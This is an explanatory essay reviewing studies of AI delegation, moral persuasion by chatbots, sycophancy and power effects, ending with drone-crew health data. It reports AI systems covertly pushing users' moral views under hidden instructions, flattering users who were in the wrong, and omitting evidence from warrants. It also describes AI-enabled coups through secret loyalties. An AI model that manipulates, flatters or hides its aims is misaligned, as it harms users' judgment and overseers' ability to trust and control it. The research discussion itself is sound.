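None of this shows value drift. Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned people to conditions in the first study, so the groups should have had similar values at the start. Yet within minutes, honesty ranged from 95% among people who reported their own rolls to about 15% among those who set the dial. A one-off choice about a few cents is very unlikely to have changed people's values that much. The experiment shows that moral restraint depends heavily on the situation, as Bandura would expect of people whose standards stay the same.

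The small stakes in these experiments make it hard to predict what people would do at work. Participants could earn at most 25 extra cents by cheating on the die rolls, and it cost only the researchers money. A sergeant who would lie about a die roll might never risk jailing an innocent person. But the sergeant might also face far more pressure, daily, than anyone in the experiments did.

Repeated moral disengagement could, in principle, gradually change a person's values. Bandura describes people who attach a high moral purpose to harmful acts and come to take pride in what they would once have condemned. They no longer need an excuse, because their standards have changed. A sergeant might begin by not asking what the AI agent leaves out of an application. After a year, the sergeant might consider it good drafting to leave out a witness's doubts, and so do the same when writing an application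 without the agent.

No published study seems to have measured people's honesty after a period of delegating to AI. The tax experiment by Köbis and colleagues comes closest. Each participant declared their own income, wrote instructions for a chatbot, and wrote instructions for a human agent, in random order. If delegating had weakened people's restraint, those who declared their own income last should have been less honest than those who did so first. The researchers recruited a large sample partly in case the order mattered, and found no sign that it did.

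This was a mild test, though. Participants delegated for only a few minutes, most of them asked for honesty, and they wrote instructions in their own words instead of using the dial, which had weakened restraint the most. A much harder test of whether restraint returns would have people delegate with the dial for a few weeks and then report rolls themselves. It would need a comparison group that delegated by explicit rules, since boredom with the task might also make people less honest.

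Participants didn't seem to come to prefer delegating, either. After trying all three ways of reporting, 74% of people in both the die-roll and the tax experiment said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. But people who say this after a short experiment may change their minds under a heavy workload, and their employers may not give them the choice.

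Restraint could also become rarer in a group without weakening in any of its members. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people choose AI agents to deal with others for them. Each person's preferences stay fixed during these dealings, but the agents change which preferences benefit the people who hold them and therefore spread. In the model, moral AI can increase cooperation at first but still make cooperative people less common, until demand for the moral AI itself declines. The model describes populations, not police departments, but promotion could have a similar effect. If a department promotes sergeants for the number of warrants they get approved, the sergeants who give their agents a vague goal and never ask how the agents reach it will rise fastest.

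## Can conversation with an AI system change a person's moral views?

Talking to an AI system might change a person's moral standards, whereas handing a dishonest act to an AI agent can let them keep their standards and avoid applying them. A sergeant who feels uneasy about a warrant can now ask a chatbot whether signing it would be wrong, and the chatbot may reply with a principle, an excuse or a compliment. In two experiments from April 2026, people's moral judgments were still different two weeks after they talked to a chatbot. This is the most direct evidence so far that AI can cause value drift.

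### A chatbot with secret instructions

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports an experiment in which 53 young adults in Hong Kong read eight short descriptions of bad behavior, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. For each one, they had 13 seconds to rate how immoral the act was, from 1 to 9, and then rated how much punishment it deserved. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and gave both ratings again. The chatbot discussed the act in four of the eight rounds and made small talk about subjects like cats and dogs in the other four. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

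The researchers had told the chatbot which way to push. It argued for leniency if the first immorality rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. (At exactly 5 it chose at random.) Its instructions cast it as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and forbade it to reveal its aim. These are the average ratings of the 26 people who had all three kinds of conversation and came back:

| Rating and conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
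|---|---|---|---|
| Immorality, argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Immorality, argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Immorality, small talk | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Punishment, argued for strictness | 3.23 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| Punishment, argued for leniency | 6.52 | 6.35 | 6.23 |
| Punishment, small talk | 4.46 | 4.49 | 4.40 |

The immorality ratings shifted in the direction the chatbot pushed, and the researchers describe the effects as large. Cohen's d, which compares a change with how much ratings vary, ranged from 0.74 to 1.58 just after the conversations and from 1.04 to over 2 at the two-week follow-up. The push toward leniency moved ratings by about half a point on a nine-point scale. The paper also reports that the effect strengthened over the two weeks, but the ratings at those two times didn't differ significantly.

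People's desire to punish changed less. Right after the conversations, it had shifted slightly more than it did after small talk, but two weeks later that overall difference was gone. The only lasting change was that people who had heard arguments for strictness wanted more punishment. People who came to see the manager's favoritism as less wrong did not clearly want to punish it less. The researchers note that the chatbot's instructions concerned only immorality, and that punishment is a separate judgment.

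The two-week result may not be entirely due to persuasion, because the chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, and hasty ratings tend to move that way on their own. Someone who gives an 8 in a hurry has more room to come down than to go up. The researchers checked for this by looking at acts that people had rated above 5 before small talk. Those ratings held steady over the five minutes of small talk, so the immediate effect looks real, but they fell significantly over the next two weeks without any persuasion. The main comparison doesn't correct for this drift, because it counts any move toward the middle as a success for the persuasive chatbot, while rises and falls after small talk cancel out.

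The study also had no group that discussed the acts with a neutral chatbot, so some of the change might have come from thinking about a snap judgment for five minutes, whoever prompted it. Some of the change may also have been in beliefs about the cases rather than in moral values. The chatbot was instructed to bring up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the wrongdoer or missing information. Someone who now suspects that the manager had little choice may blame the manager less but dislike favoritism as much as ever. Testing people on new cases would have helped to settle this, but the follow-up used the same eight.

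### Two chatbots with opposite principles

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided drifting ratings by pushing two groups in different directions. They built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, such as never intentionally sacrificing a bystander, and the other favored whatever produces the most well-being overall. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again.

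A person can become more willing to accept harm either by caring more about the good it does or by minding the harm less, and only the second is a loss of moral restraint. To separate the two, Lyu and colleagues used a method called process dissociation, which compares dilemmas where the harm would do more good than bad with dilemmas where it wouldn't.

Suppose someone rejects harm in 8 of 10 dilemmas where it does no overall good and in 6 of 10 where it does. The difference, 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, measures the person's inclination to weigh outcomes. The inclination to follow rules is the rate of rejecting beneficial harm divided by the share of cases that outcomes don't decide, or 0.6 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75. If the two counts change to 9 and 3, the scores become 0.6 and 0.75, so the person weighs outcomes more and follows rules as much as before. If the counts instead change to 5 and 3, the scores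 become 0.2 and 0.375. The person accepts beneficial harm equally often after either change, but after the second it is because the inclination to follow rules has halved.

Among people who talked to the outcome-based chatbot, outcome scores rose and rule scores stayed about the same. The rule-based chatbot raised rule scores and did not change outcome scores. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule score and 0.98 on the outcome score. Two weeks later the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73, but most of the effect remained.

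Any general tendency for answers to settle over time should affect both groups alike, so this is better evidence of lasting change than the Hong Kong experiment. However, people had exchanged two or three messages with the chatbot about each dilemma, and some may have remembered what they concluded and repeated it. Lyu and colleagues also report from a second experiment that the shifts carried over to people's views of social and political policies, which remembering those conclusions wouldn't explain.

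Both April experiments used chatbots that argued for a position. When Rahman and colleagues told ordinary chatbots not to recommend anything, people's priorities shifted during the conversation but had returned almost to normal by the next dilemma. Neither April experiment tested what people would do, and a person can say it is right to sacrifice one stranger for five without becoming more likely to hurt somebody.

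### Does it matter whether the chatbot gives reasons?

Researchers began studying ChatGPT's moral advice within weeks of its release. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, found that the early version sometimes argued for sacrificing one life to save five and sometimes against, depending on the wording of the question. They then showed people one of its answers and asked them to judge a runaway trolley dilemma. In one version, the only way to save five people is to push a stranger off a bridge in front of the trolley. Of those who read ChatGPT's argument for the sacrifice, 63% said pushing the stranger was right, compared with 25% of those who read its argument against.

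Afterwards, 80% said they would have judged the same way without the advice, but many of them must have been wrong. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the two groups should have given similar answers about how they would have judged without it. Instead, their answers differed according to the advice they had read. The analysis excluded 59% of the original participants because they misidentified either the adviser or the advice. If the people who remembered the advice were also more influenced by it, the figures overstate its influence on everyone else.

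ChatGPT's moral advice swayed people about as much without an argument as with one. In a follow-up with 1,269 people, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), 70% approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT recommended it and gave an argument, and 77% when it gave no argument. When ChatGPT advised against pushing, 27% approved with an argument and 23% without. Advice attributed to a human moral adviser had much the same effect. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people in a dilemma welcome any advice as a way out and find reasons for it afterwards.

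Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, reached the opposite conclusion. They adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group that gave obviously wrong answers. Their 165 participants in Russia judged 18 moral dilemmas. Some joined a video call with six actors, four of whom answered before they did. Others first heard answers from a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI system, though a researcher controlled it. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the voice gave answers that went against what most people think. By the researchers' measure, people conformed more to the voice when it added a sentence or two of justification, and in that case they conformed about as much as people did with the actors.

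In the human group, 56% of the answers that people gave aloud differed from what they wrote on a private form. With the reasoning voice, only 2.6% did. Venerina and colleagues infer that the voice changed people's minds, while the group changed only what they said aloud. That is possible, but the answers may also have matched because people have little reason to hide their opinion from a machine. The measure is also hard to interpret, because the paper defines it as distance from the answers of people under no influence, yet counts a small distance as high conformity.

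Repetition could explain why reasons mattered in Venerina's experiment but not in Krügel's. Krügel's participants read a single piece of advice, while Venerina's heard one strange verdict after another. Some of Venerina's participants who got no reasons told interviewers that the system must be badly trained. A justification may matter most once people have begun to suspect that an adviser is faulty.

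Some judgments may resist advice more than others. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT's advice was generally about as effective as an expert's but had less influence on decisions based on negative emotions. If the same is true of moral views, a sergeant's revulsion at beating a suspect may be harder to argue away than a view about how much evidence a warrant needs.

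### Taking the user's side

A chatbot can also affect moral judgment without arguing for anything, simply by agreeing that the user was right. AI researchers call excessive agreement and flattery sycophancy. Unlike persuasion, which aims to change a person's standards, sycophancy excuses them from meeting the standards they already have. Chatbots give anyone access to the kind of flattery that leaders have always attracted.

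In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how common this is. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so newer ones may do better or worse.

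The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or criticized it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about a point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

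People also trusted the flattering AI more, rated its replies more highly and were more inclined to use it again. Telling them that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not reduce its influence. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, so Cheng and colleagues worry that training rewards flattery.

These experiments can't show which of the two chatbots influenced people, because they had no neutral chatbot for comparison. They left one out because test readers often took neutral replies as approval. Flattery may have made people stubborn, or criticism may have made them contrite.

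*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, and its results favor the second reading. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. People with the flattering chatbot were no more certain of their views, and no less humble about what they might have got wrong, than people with the neutral one, though they were more certain than people with the challenging one. In a separate test of 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict didn't make them blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. However, Ibrahim and colleagues didn't repeat Cheng's measure of willingness to apologize.

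The flattering chatbot did affect where people turned for advice. By the end of the study, its users were nearly as inclined to consult it as their friends and family, and they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Friends often tell people when they should apologize. If people consult their friends less, flattery could weaken moral judgment over years, even if it has no measurable effect in three weeks.

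When flattery changes people's intentions, it may leave their values intact. The flattering replies in Cheng's experiments rarely mentioned the other person's point of view, and someone who never hears the other side may believe there is nothing to apologize for.

### What 1.5 million conversations contain

In experiments, researchers choose what people talk about, so the results can't show how often people bring moral questions to a chatbot on their own initiative. Sharma and colleagues looked for this in conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. An AI model graded each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" for its potential to distort the user's picture of reality, value judgments or actions. For value judgments, a case is mild if the user occasionally asks what Claude thinks is right, moderate if the user regularly treats Claude as the arbiter of right and wrong,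 and severe if the user systematically hands moral judgment over to it.

The rates of severe potential for harm below come from Anthropic's summary of the research. The last column comes from the paper and covers conversations with signs that the harm had occurred.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of reality | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
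| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 2,100 would mean about 48,000 severe cases involving value judgments each day. These figures are approximate. The model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, many moderate cases could still have been graded as severe.

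In the typical moderate or severe case, Claude judged someone the user knew, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" or telling the user to leave. Users almost always asked for these judgments and rarely disputed them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development, so an operator who uses AI to write code runs much less risk than one who uses it to decide how to treat people.

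The researchers found no distorted value judgments that they counted as real, but this is weak reassurance because they only counted cases where the user expressed regret in the same conversation. People whose values have changed will judge the result by their new values, so they may not regret it. The method would therefore tend to miss value drift, though it can catch someone who briefly acted out of character.

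### Values that nobody chose

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that models acquire preferences about what counts as a good outcome or a reasonable act from their training data and their developers' decisions. Users who take the output for neutral information may then adopt those preferences without noticing. Since a few companies supply most of the advice, this could shift a whole population's views in the same direction. People whose views had shifted would also write the text used to train later models.

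AI systems can shift a population's moral views only if they have consistent leanings and those leanings have a lasting influence on users. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite several studies that found consistent political and cultural leanings in widely used models. By contrast, the ChatGPT of 2022 swayed individuals on the trolley problem but argued both sides, so its influence on a large population would mostly have cancelled out. Lyu and colleagues showed that a model's principles can influence users for two weeks, but they showed this only for principles they had deliberately built in. There is evidence that the weaker leanings of ordinary assistants affect users briefly, but none yet that the effect lasts.

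People have long absorbed values from parents, churches and newspapers without choosing them. But these sources disagree with one another, and readers usually know a newspaper's leanings. If all the sergeants in a police force consulted the same assistant, the force would encounter less disagreement, and might mistake the assistant's judgment about acceptable risk for a plain summary of the law.

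### When the conversation helps

The same persuasive power can correct mistakes. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* cites a study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) in which people who believed in conspiracy theories discussed them with GPT-4, which durably reduced their belief. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that AI advice can improve poor decisions, reach people who can't afford a professional and suggest options that users would have missed.

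Cheng's experiments may also be relevant. If criticism influenced people more than flattery did, then a short conversation with a frank chatbot made people who were in the wrong more willing to admit it. That would still be a change in moral judgment caused by an AI system, and most people would welcome it.

Improvements in moral views are harder to recognize than improvements in factual ones. Evidence can show that a conspiracy theory is false, but it can't show in the same way whether to push the stranger off the bridge. One partial test is whether the opposite advice would have been equally persuasive. Krügel's participants moved toward whichever answer they read, so they can't all have been responding to the better argument. A person who changes their mind after hearing the best case for both sides has a stronger claim to have learned something.

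Krügel and colleagues recommend that users ask a chatbot for the arguments against its advice. A sergeant could do this in a minute before signing a warrant, but may not want to. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, 55% chose to keep using the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

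## Does having more power change the person who holds it?

If power corrupts, as people have long suspected, an AI system could change its operator simply by making them more powerful, even if it works well and never discusses right and wrong. Following one suspect around a city for a week used to take a team of detectives. With software that searches every camera, a police sergeant could do it alone in a morning, and could follow a former spouse just as easily.

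Observing powerful people can't settle whether power changed them, because those who would misuse power may be the ones who seek it. Psychologists have therefore tried to give people power, or at least the feeling of it, in laboratory experiments.

### Rewards and inhibition

The dominant theory of how power changes people comes from a 2003 paper by Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson. People with power have more resources, and fewer people can punish them. According to the theory, this makes them notice rewards more than threats, rely on quick judgments, feel more positive emotions and act with less inhibition. People without power look out for threats and hold back.

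*The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 813 samples with 269,534 participants and found good support for the theory that power makes people pursue rewards more and fear threats less. Power was linked more strongly to the pursuit of rewards than to reduced fear, and it seemed to affect behavior mostly through feelings. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) opens with the example of the person at the head of the table speaking first. On Sabey's account, that has more to do with how power feels than with how it makes people think. An effect that depends on mood should fade when the mood does, so it would be unlikely to cause value drift unless the person stays powerful.

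*Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Wei and Jiao, 2024) noted that some studies had contradicted the theory, and combined 154 studies to look for the conditions under which it holds. But a link between power and boldness can also arise because bold people rise to powerful positions, and combining studies doesn't remove that problem if many of them share it.

### Do powerful people take more risks?

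Anderson and Galinsky (2006) reported five studies of power and risk. In the first two, people were more optimistic about risks if they generally felt powerful or if the researchers had put them in a powerful frame of mind. In the third, exposing people to the idea of power without their noticing affected their preference for risky options, whether the choice was about gains or losses. In the fourth, people in a powerful frame of mind were more inclined to have unprotected sex. In the fifth, negotiators who felt powerful revealed more about what they wanted, which is risky because the other side can exploit it.

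Optimism about the risks, rather than confidence in one's own abilities, explained these effects. This suggests that power changed people's beliefs about the risks, not their appetite for risk, much as the executives became too hopeful about Nvidia's share price. The effect was also weaker when powerful people felt responsible. An AI tool would remove that safeguard if it gave its operator more power while making the harm feel like someone else's doing.

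A press release on Newswise applied the findings to heads of state and chief executives, but the participants were students. Khishignyam, Bumdari and Badamdash (2022) used Anderson and Galinsky's method in *Power, Optimism and Risk-taking in the case of Mongolia* and got results that contrasted strongly with the original ones. Culture might explain the difference, or the original effect might be fragile.

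Many studies support a link between power and risk-taking, but some of the experiments meant to show that power causes risk-taking are shaky. Experiments in this field often use priming, which means evoking an idea, for example by asking people to recall a time when they had power, and then measuring what they do next. Independent teams have often failed to reproduce priming effects of all kinds. FORRT's *From Power to Inaction*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records one failed attempt to repeat an experiment on power and mixed feelings. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to see.

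### Leaders who could take the money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), avoided priming by giving people real power over real money. In their first experiment, they randomly made 162 Swiss business students leaders, each with one or three anonymous followers in the same room. The leader alone decided how much everybody earned. The selfish choice paid the leader more but cost the followers more than the leader gained. Some leaders had three options, and others had a fourth that was more selfish still. These are the estimated shares of leaders who made a selfish choice:

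| Followers | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One | 39% | 59% |
| Three | 61% | 78% |

In the second experiment, each of the 168 leaders started with one follower and three options: 100 points for the leader and 70 for the follower, 90 each, or 150 and 10. (A hundred points were worth $2.) Before play began, the researchers asked participants what a responsible leader should do and told everyone the result. Only 3% had named the selfish option. After five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers. After five more, they also got a fourth option, which paid the leader 250 points and left each follower with 10. The other 96 leaders kept one follower and the original three options.

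Among leaders who had not initially endorsed the selfish option, 47% of those with low power never took a selfish option in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with high power. The estimated chance that a high-power leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% to 39% over successive stages, while for low-power leaders it stayed between 13% and 15%. The effect of extra followers alone fell just short of statistical significance, and most of the rise came with the more lucrative option.

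Bendahan and colleagues explain this with a formula for what a leader gets out of a choice:

U = L + l × x − θ × max(x − n, 0)

In the researchers' model, a leader gains from each unit of money taken, but feels bad about each unit beyond what the group considers acceptable. The leader exceeds that limit only if the gain from each extra unit is greater than the discomfort of taking it. If each unit is worth 1 and taking it feels like a loss of 1.2, the leader stops at the limit. The researchers assume that power reduces this discomfort. If it falls to 0.8, the same leader takes as much as the options allow.

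But a leader could behave this way without any change in how they feel about harm. When the leader took an extra 50 points, a single follower lost 60, while three followers lost only 20 each. Someone who takes money only when the gain is at least twice any one victim's loss would refuse with one follower and accept with three. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that the harm to each follower shrank, and compare this to a politician who takes a little from every taxpayer.

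The fourth option has a similar problem. Suppose breaking the norm feels as bad to a leader as losing 80 points, however much the leader takes. The leader would then break it for 150 extra points but not for 50. On this reading, having more power increased the temptation without changing the leaders' values.

Bendahan and colleagues write that even honest leaders "rather easily changed their moral perspectives" once they had power. But they asked participants what a responsible leader should do, and they asked this question only before the game. A leader who took 250 points might have given the same answer afterwards and been embarrassed at not living up to it. The experiment needed a fourth stage in which the powerful leaders went back to one follower and three options. If they had stayed more selfish than the other leaders, that would have suggested value drift. To test whether the effect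 spreads, the researchers suggest giving leaders extra power elsewhere while keeping their options for one particular follower the same.

*Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019) describes a similar game in which having more options again enabled leaders to act selfishly, replicating that part of the result. Leaders with more followers also reasoned less from moral principles. This is closer to evidence that power changes the person, but it only covers people while they hold power.

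### Does good character protect people?

*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) argues that power makes people act more on the traits they already have. The paper focuses on moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while those with a strong one acted less selfishly. If this is right, giving the same AI tool to two police sergeants could make one more scrupulous and the other less, without changing the average across their department.

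Bendahan and colleagues found that honesty did not protect leaders in the same way, though they had expected it to. Honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at first, but power increased their selfishness about as much as anyone else's. The two findings may be compatible, because an honest disposition differs from a moral identity, and because DeCelles and colleagues studied a feeling of power, while Bendahan's leaders could take real money at other people's expense. An organisation would be unwise to assume from this evidence that hiring honest people solves the problem.

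In Bendahan's experiment, power had a stronger effect on people with high testosterone. Mead (2018) found that gaining power increased the exploitative, entitled part of narcissism among people with high testosterone. This increase could count as value drift if it lasted.

Having little power can also make people behave worse. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* reports that people with less power lie more to promote themselves. An AI tool that gave a junior officer more standing might give that officer one less reason to lie.

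### Values outside their usual range

Three followers and a few dollars give a person little power. The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued since 2018 that the greater danger comes from amounts of power nobody has held before. *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* starts from two familiar weaknesses of machine learning. A system that performs well on inputs like those it learned from can fail on different ones, and an attacker can often construct an input that makes it fail. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of the same weaknesses.

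People form their values in circumstances where they can affect only a few others, most of whom can push back. A person who behaves decently has been tested only in those circumstances. *Human safety problem*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, quotes a post in which Dai suggests thinking of a human as "a really badly designed AI" with unclear goals and many security holes. On this view, AI could give someone so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. It could also offer pleasures that some part of their motivation can't resist, or produce a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

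Even an AI assistant that honestly tries to find what its user wants most will try many options, and may settle on one that exploits a flaw in the user's judgment. Dai's second problem is deliberate manipulation by people who use AI to change others' values for their own benefit. The attacker has the easier task, because they can easily check whether the target now behaves as they want. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

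The camera search is a modest example of the first problem. A sergeant in 1990 never had to decide whether to follow a former spouse around the city, because it would have taken six colleagues and an explanation. The sergeant may have had a firm principle against it or may never have had the chance. Neither the sergeant nor anyone else could tell which until software let one person do it alone.

There are several objections to Dai's analogy between people and machine learning systems. People have met radically new conditions before, such as the printing press and the industrial city, and their values didn't become random. But those changes took generations, and the people who first got the new powers usually met resistance. People can also recognize that a situation is strange and stop to think or ask someone, which a simple image classifier can't do. That ability does little for a sergeant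 who has used the camera search every day for a year and no longer finds it strange.

Another reply is that AI could improve people's judgment as well as strain it. Dai agrees that AI might support moral reflection, and has suggested transferring power from unsafe humans to AI systems designed to be safe. Someone would still have to use human judgment, which Dai distrusts, to decide that the AI systems' values were better.

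Dai also faces the problem of telling corrupted values from improved ones. The argument gives good reason to expect values to become less predictable far outside past experience, but not to expect that they will always get worse. Bendahan's results fit this argument, since the leaders' stated principles had presumably never been tested by that temptation, but having three followers instead of one is far from unprecedented power.

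### When nobody is left to refuse

A leader's conduct can also get worse even if the leader hasn't changed, because it depends partly on whether subordinates go along. Subordinates who receive an improper order can refuse it, leak it or resign. In August 1991, hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building. The troops refused, and the coup collapsed within days for reasons that had little to do with the plotters' values.

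*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, applies this to AI. A coup usually needs many people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a head of state could replace those people with machines loyal only to the leader. *AI-enabled coups* describes two other routes. The developers of an AI system could build in a secret loyalty to themselves, which would remain after a government or an army adopted the system. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and break into computers. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Filan interviews Davidson about the argument, starting with how people stage coups without AI.

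A small calculation shows how much restraint can come from other people. Suppose the sergeant wants to hide evidence and needs four junior officers to go along, each with a 20% chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all four comply is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

The chance that the request succeeds is 0.80 with only one officer and 1 with an AI agent that always obeys. The agent therefore makes success more than twice as likely as it was with several officers. The real difference could be smaller, because a dishonest sergeant picks compliant officers, or larger, because one refusal can encourage others. A sergeant who expects someone to object may also never make the request.

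Because of that last possibility, the loss of a check on someone's behavior can easily be mistaken for a change in the person. The sergeant may have wanted to make improper requests all along and started only once the officers were gone. If the requests stop when the process includes a human colleague again, the sergeant was probably responding to the risk of exposure. If they continue in front of someone who might report them, it is more likely that the sergeant has changed.

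Subordinates are an unreliable check on a leader. Many of the people Köbis and colleagues asked to cheat did so, and junior officers sometimes commit abuses that no superior ordered. An AI system that consistently refused unlawful requests could be a better check. The danger comes from a system that obeys whoever controls it, even if its developers consider such obedience a success. The people who could have stopped a leader from seizing power with such a system would also have been the ones overseeing it. One comment under *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong adds that the leader would also have to trust the AI, because few people would be available to keep it under control.

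### Leaders who hear only agreement

Subordinates can block a leader's orders, and their objections also give the leader information. An officer who objects to hiding evidence tells the sergeant that a decent person finds it shocking, and may describe the suspect's family. A leader who stops hearing objections loses that information, and over years might come to see the conduct as normal. Losing this check could therefore change the leader, although it would take a long study to show it.

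Leaders have long lacked frank advice because the people around them depend on their favor. They also tend to use less of the advice they get. Bendahan and colleagues cite experiments in which power made people ignore advice, consider others' perspectives less and become overconfident.

Leaders already have too many advisers who flatter them, and AI could improve this or make it worse. A chatbot can't be promoted, so it could give a police chief criticism that captains would withhold. But the ordinary people in the experiments on flattering AI tended to prefer it, which gives companies a reason to sell it. A chief who is used to praise might discount a chatbot's flattery, or might find its agreement especially convincing because a machine seems to have nothing to gain.

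The bigger change may be in who is left to advise the person in power. Suppose a chief has nine aides who agree with everything and one who doesn't. Adding a flattering chatbot to that group makes little difference. But if the chief replaces all ten aides with the chatbot, the chief loses the only one who disagreed.

### Commanding machines instead of people

Bendahan's leaders held power over other people, and Anderson and Galinsky mostly studied a feeling of power, so neither experiment shows what happens to someone who directs a team of AI agents. Keltner's theory suggests the effect could be similar, because the agents give their operator more resources and remove the need for cooperation from people who might interfere, both of which should reduce inhibition. But if power changes people because they get used to deciding what happens to subordinates, directing software may change them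 much less. An operator might even feel less powerful if the agents work too fast to follow.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people to run a project with AI agents, with human assistants or alone. After several weeks, researchers would ask participants how powerful they felt and have them divide money with a stranger who had no part in the project. They would then take away the agents and assistants and repeat the test a month later. Extra selfishness would be a sign of value drift only if it persisted after the agents were gone.

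## What do studies of military drone crews show?

There are no long-term studies of people who direct teams of AI agents, but military doctors have studied drone crews for about two decades. These crews are the nearest precedent for operators of powerful AI tools, because they kill through a screen, from safety, and many do it for years. The Council on Foreign Relations explains in *Humans Behind Remotely Piloted Aircraft* that an American crew has a pilot, who flies the aircraft and fires the missile, and a sensor operator, who watches the camera and guides the missile to its target.

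In June 2010 Philip Alston, the UN's investigator of extrajudicial executions, warned that ordering killings far from the battlefield could lead to a "Playstation" mentality, according to Reuters' *UN investigator calls for halt to CIA drone killings* (2010). The fear is that people who watch deaths on a monitor will come to treat them like deaths in a game. Alston was criticizing the CIA's strikes in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and wanted only regular armed forces to carry them out, under proper oversight. He also objected, in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010), that targeted killing policies had blurred and expanded the legal limits. If a government widens the list of people its crews may kill, the crews will kill more people even if their own values stay the same.

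Most research on drone crews concerns their health, especially post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which memories of a terrible experience keep intruding and the person avoids reminders and feels on edge. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022) point out in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* that crews with a video-game mentality might have less PTSD, because the deaths would affect them less. Low rates would therefore be consistent with Alston's fear, but they could also occur because nobody is shooting at the crews, so health records are only indirect evidence about values.

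### What the medical records show

Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared drone pilots with conventional pilots in the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center's *Medical Surveillance Monthly Report* (2013). They searched the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan, from October 2003 to the end of 2011. The table gives new cases per 1,000 pilots per year:

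| Outcome | Drone pilots | Conventional pilots | Ratio after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mental health diagnosis | 10.9 | 6.0 | 1.3 (0.9 to 1.9) |
| Any mental health counseling | 8.8 | 7.0 | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.4) |
| PTSD | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 (0.2 to 2.2) |
| All outcomes together | 25.0 | 15.9 | 1.1 (0.9 to 1.5) |

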